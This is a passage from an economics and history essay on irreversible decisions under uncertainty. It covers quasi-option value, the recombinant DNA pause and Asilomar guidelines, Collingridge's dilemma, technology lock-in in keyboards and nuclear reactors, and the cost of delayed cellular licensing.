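For a person living off savings, by contrast, the prospect of better information about investments has two opposing effects. Spending is irreversible, and better information makes the remaining money more productive, which is a reason to spend less now. But it also makes the person better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. Epstein found that the balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risks that are proportional to their wealth. A person with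 a value of 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth. The prospect of better information leads people to save more if their value is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

Twenty years later, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied the same reasoning to a substance that may prove toxic, with the greenhouse effect in mind. They found that people should use less of it now because science will later reveal how harmful it is only if "prudence", which measures how much a person saves because the future is risky, is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For the consumers in Epstein's example, with relative risk aversion γ and consumption c, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and absolute risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1, which is Epstein's result. Scientific progress is therefore a weaker argument for early cuts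 in use than the wild-land case suggests.

Epstein's last case is a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers after learning more. Better information reduces the order for machines only if workers can replace machines very easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the percentage rise in output when the firm uses 1 per cent more of both. If μ is one half, the elasticity has to be above 2. Otherwise better information leads the firm to order more machines, even though it cannot return them, because having them lets it hire and produce more if the news is good.

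A regulator can be in the same position as this firm. If it expects good evidence next year, it may have reason to train inspectors or build a testing laboratory this year. The regulator could not recover the money, but without this preparation it could not act on the evidence.

Economists continued to argue long afterwards about how often the irreversibility effect holds. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) concludes that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, and that Epstein's theorem also covers problems in which the benefits in one period depend on what happened in another. The effect fails, however, when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. In Epstein's savings example, these are people with high relative risk aversion.

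### Information that comes only from developing

Every result so far assumes learning by waiting, meaning that the evidence arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. A. Myrick Freeman of Bowdoin College challenged this assumption in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* (1984), and Miller and Lad independently did the same in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984).

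Freeman repeated the case at a meeting of economists in Dallas that December, in a paper reprinted in Smith, Desvousges and Freeman (1985), *Valuing Changes in Hazardous Waste Risks*. If the planner does not know what preservation is worth, waiting and doing research may provide the answer. But if the planner does not know what development will cost or earn, the only way to find out may be to develop a little. The value of information is then a reason to develop a little, so quasi-option value is no longer only an argument for leaving land alone. Freeman saw it as a reason to compare every strategy that would produce useful information, including a small trial.

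Freeman also suspected that economists, including Freeman in some early work, had found option value and quasi-option value while looking for extra benefits to count in favor of preservation.

The disagreement was partly about a definition. Freeman had also argued that quasi-option value could be negative when learning comes with time. Fisher and Hanemann answered that Freeman had instead calculated the whole advantage of waiting over developing. With a first-period gain of 40, that advantage is 60 − 68 = −8, while quasi-option value is 32. Quasi-option value is never negative when learning comes with time, but it can be too small to make waiting the better choice.

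The two sides agreed that quasi-option value should not be added to the other benefits as a separate item. A planner who has worked out that waiting is worth 60 has already included the quasi-option value of 32, and adding it would count it twice. Freeman remarked that anybody who knows enough to calculate quasi-option value no longer needs it. That is true of a careful analyst, but the figure is still useful for measuring the error in a conventional cost-benefit study.

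Fisher and Hanemann conceded the logic of the main objection, that the case for some development is stronger if information comes only from development. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they gave two contrasting cases. An oil company may not know whether a structure under the sea off California holds enough oil to be worth extracting, and it can find out by drilling exploratory wells. A planner who wonders whether the plants in a forest have medical uses can find out by sending biologists, and would learn nothing by clearing the forest.

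They thought the forest was the more typical case, because the uncertainty in most disputes over wild land is about the value of preservation or the environmental cost of development. They gave examples but did not count cases. Even an exploratory oil well provides only commercial information, since it shows whether there is oil but not what a large spill would do to the coast.

The balance is often different for a new technology because the main unknown is usually how the product will affect its users. The dispute over dependent and independent learning therefore returned, almost unchanged, in 2020s models of how fast to adopt AI.

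### How much use it takes to learn

Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal the whole truth. Fisher and Hanemann's second reply was that the right policy depends on how much development is needed to reveal it, and on how quickly the returns to further development diminish. The original example, with a first-period gain of 10, shows how much difference this makes.

If developing a share c of the land reveals the truth, the planner gains 10c in the first period. In the second, the planner develops the rest if the news is good, and otherwise is left with a loss of 80c. The total is

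10c + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80c = 60 − 22c.

Learning may instead be uncertain, with the chance of learning the truth equal to the share developed, d. If the planner learns nothing, developing the rest is still the better bet. The total is then 28 + 42d − 32d², which is highest when d is about two thirds.

| How the planner learns | Best first-period development | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From research that costs nothing | None | 60 |
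| From developing any amount at all | A token amount | Just under 60 |
| From developing at least a tenth | A tenth | 57.8 |
| From developing at least half | Half | 49 |
| With a chance equal to the share developed | About two thirds | 41.8 |
| Not at all | All of it | 38 |

Freeman's own assumption therefore leads to preserving almost all the land and developing a small part as a trial. Large-scale development in the first period makes sense only if a small trial would teach little. The table also helps in choosing between a trial and a research programme that would answer the same question. If a tenth of the land is enough for the trial, it costs 2.2 more than free research would, so research is better only if it costs less than 2.2.

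In every row but the last, the planner develops less than one who ignores the chance to learn and so develops everything. The chance to learn can also lead a planner to develop more. If the odds are reversed, so that the loss has a probability of 0.6, and there is no first-period gain, development has an average value of −8, and a planner who ignores learning never develops the land. If developing a tenth would reveal the truth, the trial is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 8 = 35.2. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that learning by doing can have either effect, but in the published version of their reply (1987) they still called the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

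These figures depend on the trial staying as small as the planner made it. A road through a tenth of a forest leaves most of the rest standing. But if a trial could spread on its own, as one with a living organism might, a harmful outcome would bring the whole loss of 80 instead of a tenth of it. With the reversed odds, the trial would then be worth 40 − 48 = −8, and the planner should not run it.

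## The recombinant DNA pause and Collingridge's dilemma (1974–1982)

A small trial may not stay small if what is being tested can multiply and spread. Molecular biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into DNA from another. The resulting recombinant DNA could multiply inside bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which also lives in the human gut.

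In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that spliced DNA replicated in E. coli, using a method simple enough for other laboratories to copy. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

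### Seven months without certain experiments

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or abandoned. Nobody could enforce the request, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

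About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had hardly any new evidence about the risk. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. On the last morning, a large majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

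The meeting's main practical advance was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted there. Researchers would use bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to sealed rooms. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended matching containment to the estimated risk, starting with stricter standards and revising them as knowledge improved. They continued to defer the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as copying toxin genes.

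### Learning behind containment

The day after the conference, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. NIH issued its own, stricter guidelines in June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, with ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. A second scale, EK1 to EK3, applied to the bacteria. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 strains had to be so weak that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

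The earlier example of the wild land shows what containment is worth. With a 0.4 chance of a gain of 100 and a 0.6 chance of a loss of 80, a trial on a tenth of the land was worth 35.2 if it stayed there. If a harmful trial escapes with probability e and then causes a loss of L, the trial is worth

40 − 0.6 × [8(1 − e) + eL].

With L at 80, the trial is worth running if e is below about 81 per cent. If an escape would cost 80,000, e has to be below about 1 in 1,360. Strict containment can therefore make an otherwise unjustifiable experiment reasonable, and it lets learning by doing begin before anyone knows the size of the danger. This mattered because, as Fredrickson notes, the experiments the scientists thought most hazardous were the ones that would eventually provide the answers.

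Containment also makes evidence of safety harder to interpret. NIH relaxed the rules partly because years of experiments with E. coli had caused no harm. But if containment leaves only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a harmful organism, a record without harm lowers a 50 per cent prior belief that the organism is harmful to just under 49 per cent. Evidence about the host bacterium was more useful, because it would still apply if containment failed.

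Some of that evidence was available in 1975. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, and William Smith presented experiments at Asilomar in which K-12 seemed unlikely to pass its plasmids, small rings of DNA, to other gut bacteria. Most of the audience knew more about genes than about infection. When Anderson asked the panel that had proposed the most detailed restrictions how many of them had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, its members admitted having too little experience. Specialists did not rule out a serious risk that K-12 could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen until a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts.

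Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and others at NIH also ran a direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into E. coli and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. They published the results in 1979, after NIH had begun to relax the guidelines. NIH also published its proposed plan for a general programme of risk assessment that year, almost five years after Berg and the other signatories had asked for one.

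Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the revisions.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lighter containment for E. coli experiments, and a procedure for further amendments |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers need notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other host cells |
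| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Rules still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review of certain experiments |

Researchers used K-12 in about 80 per cent of studies, so the 1981 exemption freed most of the field, seven years after the original letter. That year David Baltimore, another signatory, and Allan Campbell proposed making the whole code voluntary, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for the compulsory version.

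### What it cost

The deferral imposed little burden because it lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, but the guidelines imposed more. NIH banned certain work outright and acknowledged that other projects would have to wait for suitable laboratories and approved bacteria. High-containment rooms were scarce and expensive. Fredrickson, NIH's director, estimated that the controversy took between a third and a half of his working time from 1976 to 1978. By 1978 officials had concluded that the original rules were stricter than necessary, so part of this burden did little to improve public safety.

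Berg later suggested that early caution had helped the technology succeed. Caution may have reassured the public, but the pause also drew public attention to the danger. Fredrickson recalls about five years of recrimination after Asilomar. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry* (2015) reports that on the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a ban that would have applied to Harvard and MIT. The council soon voted for a local moratorium. Nobody can say which effect was larger without a comparable field that never paused.

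Congress came close to replacing the guidelines with a law. Between 1976 and 1979 members introduced at least twelve bills, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and others would have stopped all the research until the risk had been assessed. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

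NIH had already explained in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that it preferred guidelines because containment rules would need prompt revision and laws are slow to change. The five revisions in 40 months support that reasoning, at least as an argument against a statute that fixed the containment levels itself. Congress could also have let an agency set those levels, which would have kept the flexibility and covered private companies. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and a 1980 bill requiring them to report their work to the government also failed.

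### Why other fields may not be able to copy it

The field was small enough for many of its leaders to meet in one room. They also had a personal reason to be careful, because a dangerous organism would probably infect laboratory staff first. An industry whose customers or neighbours bear the risk has less reason to stop.

NIH funded most of the research, so it could punish a breach by withdrawing money and did not need new legal powers. This threat is weak where private investors fund the work. Commercial interest in gene splicing was still small in 1974, so the scientists had little money to lose by keeping their agreement, but Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that this interest was growing during the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and named Cohen and Boyer as the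 inventors. Both had signed the letter. Boyer helped to found the company Genentech in 1976. In the race to produce human insulin that followed, a university team in San Francisco broke the guidelines.

Researchers could also study the feared harm in a laboratory, for example by feeding bacteria to mice or measuring whether the bacteria survived in soil. The organisers of Asilomar left out questions that such tests could not settle, including the genetic modification of people and military uses. The 1976 guidelines also banned the deliberate release of modified organisms, so the early experiments revealed little about how such organisms would behave on a farm.

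### Collingridge's dilemma

While NIH was relaxing its rules, David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in England, published *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows its harms, but once they are clear, "control has become costly and slow", partly because other technologies have come to depend on it. This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma.

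Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he thought early decisions involve ignorance, which a probability only disguises. That is an objection to models of quasi-option value, which need a probability of harm to produce a recommendation. Collingridge recommended judging a decision by how easily people could discover and correct a mistake, a quality he called corrigibility. He also favored decisions that keep other options open and have a low control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong. If nobody knows that cost, he recommended choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money.

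Suppose one large plant would gain 60 if a technology works and lose 100 if it does not, while several small plants would together gain 45 or lose 10. The large plant is better only if the chance of failure is below one in seven. A planner who cannot justify a forecast that optimistic should build the small plants, and does not need an exact estimate of the risk. Forecasting can still be valuable. If the chance of failure is 30 per cent, the small plants are worth 28.5 on average and the large one 12. A planner with a perfect forecast would build the large plant when it was going to succeed and nothing otherwise, which is worth 42 on average.

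Forecasts can also appear to confirm themselves, as in Collingridge's example of electricity. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations in case it does. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as predicted. Planners count the cost of a shortage but not that of overbuilding, so small plants and energy saving look riskier than they are. Collingridge's warning signs of an inflexible technology were long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure.

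The DNA case only partly fits the first half of the dilemma. In 1974 control was easy and there was almost no evidence of harm, as Collingridge would have expected, yet the scientists still had good reason to act. Their restrictions were easy to reverse, so they did not need to show that the danger was real. They applied something close to his remedy, keeping decisions easy to correct, to the rule itself. The guidelines took more than a year to reflect the evidence from Falmouth, but each revision needed only a notice, a public meeting and the director's decision.

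### Criticisms of the dilemma

Critics including Ron Johnston in 1984 and Asle Kiran in 2012 objected that Collingridge separated technology from society, as if officials controlled an invention only after it was finished. Collingridge replied that the story of a technology obviously included its social side. Kiran argued that people can influence a design while it is still taking shape, so the choice is not simply between acting early and acting late. The DNA case supports Kiran, since the most useful intervention came in the middle of development, when Brenner and others changed the bacteria to make the research safer without stopping it.

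Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the affected people he wanted to involve in decisions, or how to give them influence. Asilomar had the same weakness. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would benefit from genetic engineering and who would bear the risks, but did not. In December 1978 the government added 14 members to NIH's advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson feared that lay members would not understand the science but later decided that they had reduced political tension.

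Collingridge went further and wanted each interest group to have a veto. That fits badly with his wish for decisions that people can correct quickly. If every group in the DNA dispute had held a veto, opponents could have blocked each relaxation of the rules, making them much harder to correct.

Genus and Stirling also ask whether small, reversible steps are enough for a problem such as climate change, which calls for fast, large-scale change. The gene-splicing case cannot settle this question, because delay held back some research but did not allow an existing harm to grow.

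The second half of the dilemma is harder to test against this case. NIH could use mice to test for the harm it feared, without waiting for the technique to be widely used. The hazard also proved small, so officials never had to withdraw the technique from an industry that relied on it. Doing so would have been much harder by 1980. That June, the Supreme Court ruled that companies could patent genetically engineered organisms, and NIH still had no authority over firms that did not take its money.

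## How early decisions fixed reactor designs and mobile phone networks (1985–2000)

In the 1980s economists described a simpler reason than Collingridge's why an early choice can be hard to change. Each adoption can make a design more attractive, either because makers learn to build it more cheaply or because users gain from sharing it. When this happens, a small early lead can become permanent. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

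Alfred Marshall noticed in 1890 that if costs fall as firms grow, the market should go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but theory could not predict which firm that would be. The economist and engineer W. Brian Arthur resolved this problem in the 1980s by treating a market as a sequence of choices that small random events can tip, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. The first version of his paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, was a 1983 working paper at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. He rewrote it 14 times over six years.

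### A lead of four

Suppose designs A and B compete, and buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value them the other way around. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 1 to its value.

The first buyers follow their own tastes. If A is three sales ahead, a buyer who prefers B would do equally well with either and is assumed to choose B. If A is four ahead, even this buyer does better with A. From then on everyone chooses A, because each purchase adds to its lead.

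Until one design leads by four buyers, each new buyer is equally likely to choose either design. It takes 16 buyers, on average, for one design to gain that lead. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which the buyers would arrive, could not predict which design would win.

In this version, each design suits half the buyers, so neither is better. If 60 per cent of buyers prefer B, the market still settles on A about one time in six. If the government buys two units of A before the market opens, that probability rises to 42 per cent.

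The market can also settle on a worse design when everybody has the same tastes. Suppose design A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with each adopter, while design B starts at 7 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and every later buyer chooses A for the same reason. The first ten buyers get 145 in total. They would have got 205 if they had all chosen B, but no single buyer had a reason to go first.

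### The keyboard dispute

In 1985 the Stanford economic historian Paul David described the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. The layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriter makers were trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought the machines that typists could use, and schools taught what employers had bought. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be faster. US Navy trials in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anybody switched.

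Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They pointed out that Dvorak had been the Navy's expert on such studies during the war and had a financial interest in the result. In a better-controlled government test in 1956, retrained typists took weeks to regain their old speed and then improved no faster than QWERTY typists who received the same extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also rejected the other standard example, the victory of the VHS videotape format over Beta, arguing that buyers wanted the longer recording time of VHS tapes.

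They argued more broadly that lock-in to a clearly worse design gives somebody a chance to make money. In the example with identical buyers, the owner of B could win the market by giving the first buyer a discount of about 3. After ten people have bought A, the owner would need discounts totaling about 35 across five buyers, which is worthwhile only if enough buyers are still to come.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three cases. An early choice may persist without doing harm. It may turn out badly, although nobody could have known at the time. Or people may have missed a better option that they knew about and could have reached. Only the last is a market failure that a well-informed government could have prevented, and they thought proven cases were very rare.

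The keyboard is therefore weak evidence for harmful lock-in. But discounts can prevent such lock-in only if somebody owns the better design and can afford to promote it, and Arthur's model has no such owner. Discounts also cannot correct a regulator's mistake, because they cannot win customers for a design that the law forbids.

### From submarines to power stations

Nuclear reactors are a more serious example because the stakes were larger and governments paid for the winning design's early lead. Most power reactors use ordinary "light" water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The main early alternatives were gas-cooled reactors, which used graphite to slow the neutrons, and reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, applied Arthur's theory to this history and concluded that light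 water dominated the market even though experts considered it inferior to other designs.

The US Navy made the first important choice when Admiral Hyman Rickover's team developed a compact reactor for submarines that used pressurised light water. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, adapting a naval design was the fastest way to get one, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. Construction at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began within months, and the plant was running less than four years later. Milton Shaw, who led that project for Rickover, took charge of the government's reactor development programme in 1964. By then, private firms were extending the Navy's design.

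The American government also offered loans and fuel to European utilities that bought American reactors. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis had this kind of early discount in mind, but the firms that could afford it owned the design that was already ahead. A large enough discount can win the market for a design even if it is not the best one.

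Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and attributes light water's eventual dominance largely to factors outside the technology. In 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water. That decision fits Cowan's account, because there was far more experience with light water by then, but it also fits the simpler explanation that light water was cheaper.

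There is strong evidence that light water had a head start, but much weaker evidence that the world lost a better reactor. Nobody knows what gas-cooled or heavy-water plants would have cost after the same amount of development. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran very reliably in the early 1980s, which supports Cowan. Britain's experience of continuing with gas-cooled reactors is evidence against him, since Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, did not supply electricity until 1983. *Nuclear Power* (National Academies, 1992) compared advanced designs on criteria such as safety and cost, but it had to compare vendors' proposals with a technology that had operated for decades.

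In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is probably a case in which nobody could have known which reactor design was best. A government could still have avoided settling the choice by accident if it had paid for several plants of each type before any design had a large lead. That would have been expensive, but it would have produced the evidence needed to compare them.

### What slow licensing cost

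American regulators made the opposite mistake with mobile phones, holding back a technology that worked. A cellular network divides a city into small areas, each with its own antenna, so that many callers can reuse the same frequencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into frequencies for mobile phones in 1968, and the technology was ready by the early 1970s. But the first American commercial service, in Chicago, did not open until late 1983. Japan had started in 1979 and the Scandinavian countries soon afterwards, with equipment that AT&T's Bell Labs had invented. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, also counts more than a decade between the first proposals and a working service.

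The FCC could not decide whether to give AT&T a monopoly, exclude it, or let it compete with others. It settled on two licences per city, one of them for the local telephone company. It then began hearings to choose the best applicant for the second licence, but when these seemed likely to get bogged down in legal disputes, it switched to lotteries for the smaller markets.

In 1991 Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley published the first well-known estimate of what the United States lost through the FCC's delay in licensing cellular phone service. They assumed that the service could have started ten years earlier. Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, report the estimate as more than $86 billion.

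Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated the loss from a demand curve, as Peltzman had done for drugs. Hausman compared prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest American cellular markets from 1989 to 1993. The cheapest plan for 160 minutes a month ranged from $55 in Buffalo to $125 in New York. Allowing for income, population, commuting time and the year, a 1 per cent higher price went with about 0.5 per cent fewer subscribers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the consumer surplus is

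surplus = ½ × yearly spending ÷ 0.51.

Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile phone service, so the surplus was also about $24 billion. Hausman's second method used a demand curve on which some people would pay any price. The area under such a curve is infinite, so he counted only the gain from the fall in price since 1985, which was $49.8 billion a year.

To find the cost of the delay, Hausman asked what Americans would have gained in 1983 if they had already had mobile phones for ten years.

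| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 per cent higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 per cent higher and demand half as large | $16.7 billion |

Hausman put the total cost to consumers at close to $100 billion, which equals six years at the lowest of these figures.

The FCC probably did not know how many people wanted the service it was delaying. In the early 1980s AT&T expected about one million American mobile phone subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996. Officials could not have learned this by waiting, because demand would become clear only once the service was on sale. The years of delay therefore produced much less information than the trials that the 1962 drug law required.

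Hausman's range is wide. Hausman suggested raising the lower figure from $24 billion to $31.2 billion because some customers paid $125 a month, but this seems to count the whole $125 as gain without subtracting the bill. The original figure is more convincing. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the paper, accepted it as a lower bound because it needed few assumptions. Pakes had little confidence in the statistical model, and pointed out that it left out car phones and ordinary telephones, which could be substitutes.

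The weakest part of the $100 billion estimate is its overly optimistic assumption that prices in 1983 were only 50 per cent higher than in 1994. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, noted in another comment that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, the 1983 price is about $72 a month, more than the $49 that the average subscriber later paid for service. In the 1970s a mobile phone would have been a costly fixture in a car, so the loss for most of that decade must have been far below $16.7 billion a year. The delay was still expensive, since businesses would have paid a lot for a car phone, but $100 billion is better read as an upper estimate.

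Rosston also argued that the delay had a benefit. In 1974 and 1975 the FCC had planned to license one operator in each area, and the delay gave it time to decide on two. If the delay cost $100 billion, then at a discount rate of 5 per cent the second operator would have had to bring consumers an extra $5 billion a year indefinitely to make up for it. That is possible, but the FCC could have licensed one firm in 1975 and added a second when it was ready.

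The evidence suggests that licensing a second mobile phone operator after the first would have worked. In most cities the local telephone company started a year or two before its rival, and Hausman found that by 1996 the rival had overtaken it in many of them. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, studied 140 countries from 1981 to 1997 and found that a second operator increased the growth of mobile phone use more when it entered after the first than when both started together. Growth sped up in the year before the second operator arrived, probably because the first was trying to win customers before it faced competition.

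Gruber and Verboven also found that countries that issued their first licence late were slow to catch up, although their mobile use grew faster afterwards. Even among countries that began with similar numbers of users, the gap would not close until about 2002, or as late as 2019 in other versions of their model.

### One European standard, several American ones

The FCC also had to decide whether all networks should use the same technology. For the first generation of analogue phones, the United States required a single standard, while European countries used several incompatible ones. For the digital networks that replaced them in the late 1980s and 1990s, European governments agreed on one standard, GSM, and reserved frequencies for it in 1987. The FCC let the firms that won its new licences choose their own technology, and at one point four digital systems had nearly national coverage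 in the United States.

Europe's early choice of a standard was only one of the differences that may help explain why mobile phones were more common there than in the United States. In 2000 the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* put American mobile phone ownership at just over 35 per cent, and by the end of that year Britain, Italy and Finland had all passed 70 per cent. American subscribers, unlike Europeans, usually paid to receive calls. Local calls from ordinary telephones were also cheaper in the United States, which made a mobile phone less useful.

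Comparisons of many countries can separate these causes better, but few countries had let standards compete. Gruber and Verboven counted 13 with more than one analogue system and eight with more than one digital system. In most of their detailed estimates, competing analogue systems reduced the yearly growth of mobile use by six or seven percentage points, though the effect vanished in one version of the model. Their estimates for digital systems were also negative but too uncertain to show much. In *Entry, standards and competition* (2005), Koski and Kretschmer corrected for differences between countries that launched digital networks early and those that launched late, and found that a single standard brought earlier launches and faster growth.

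User growth does not measure how the technology developed. Qualcomm developed one of the American systems, CDMA. GSM gives each caller a slot of time on a shared channel, whereas CDMA lets callers transmit at once and separates them by code, which usually fits more calls into the same frequencies. Qualcomm first demonstrated CDMA publicly in 1989, two years after Europe had reserved frequencies for GSM. Because American operators were free to choose, some built large CDMA networks, and the method became the basis of the third generation of mobile phones in Europe as well. If every government had imposed GSM, nobody would have tested CDMA on millions of customers. As with thalidomide, one part of the world benefited from evidence that another part had suffered some harm in gathering.

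Cabral and Salant (2009) explain in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* why competing standards might encourage research. In their model, two firms try to improve a technology, and a firm must spend ½ρ² to succeed with probability ρ. If the firms share a standard, each benefits from the other's success and so has less reason to spend. If they have separate standards, the winner can demand better terms when they later agree on a common one.

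Suppose that success is worth 0.5 to each firm under a shared standard, and that winning with a separate standard is worth an extra 0.1. The model's formulas give

- shared standard: ρ = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33
- separate standards: ρ = 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.40.

The chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 56 to 64 per cent. Firms therefore prefer to stay incompatible until one makes the breakthrough, and then standardise. This is also best for society if incompatibility costs little in the meantime and consumers bear only a small part of that cost.

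Firms that hold patents on a shared standard can charge royalties for their improvements, so they have more reason to do research than the model allows. Cabral and Salant accept that reality lies between their two extremes and that a mandated standard can be better for consumers when incompatibility is expensive. Their result is a reason not to impose a standard early by default, but it does not show that GSM was a mistake. Europeans got mobile phones sooner, and they later got CDMA technology too.

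### Lock-in with and without a rule

Arthur's example shows when a rule is responsible for lock-in. If each earlier adopter adds 1 to a design's value, the market will settle on one design even without a rule. A rule that requires A only determines which design wins, and repealing it makes no difference once A has four more adopters than B. If earlier adopters add nothing, A and B can share the market indefinitely. Under a rule that requires A, each buyer who prefers B then loses 3 in value, but can switch to B as soon as the government repeals the rule.

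No law created the keyboard layout or required utilities to buy light-water reactors, although licensing rules that suited light water later made rival designs harder to introduce. The government influenced the reactor market as a customer and sponsor, and light water kept its lead after the early subsidies ended, so repealing rules would have done little to bring back the alternatives. An industry can also obtain a rule through lobbying, as RCA did against FM radio, and such a rule may last as long as the industry keeps lobbying for it.

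GSM is closer to the case in which earlier adopters add nothing to a system's value for later ones. Subscribers can call people on any network, so most have little reason to care which system their friends use. A common standard helps travellers and lets manufacturers spread their costs over more handsets, but these benefits were too small to drive out rival systems. Gruber and Verboven found no country with competing systems in which one had taken the whole market. So Europe stayed on one standard mainly because of the rule that reserved frequencies for GSM. The European Union opened those frequencies to newer systems in 2009.

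Europe could also switch standards easily because mobile equipment has a short life. Subscribers replaced their handsets every few years, and the third generation needed new frequencies and new equipment. Cabral and Salant report that a GSM operator would have paid about the same to move to either of the two main third-generation systems, both of which used CDMA. An early choice of phone standard lasted about one generation of equipment, whereas a utility that chose a reactor in the 1960s expected to run it for decades.

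## Rules as irreversible investments, precaution and genetically modified crops (1994–2014)

A utility that orders a reactor cannot recover most of its money if people later want less electricity than it forecast. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a positive expected return, the usual test for investing, is not enough to justify a project that a firm could postpone. A firm that can wait holds something like a call option, the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the project's cost. Economists call this approach "real options". The reasoning is the same as for quasi-option value, but the usual result is a hurdle, the multiple of its cost that a project must be worth before a firm should start it.

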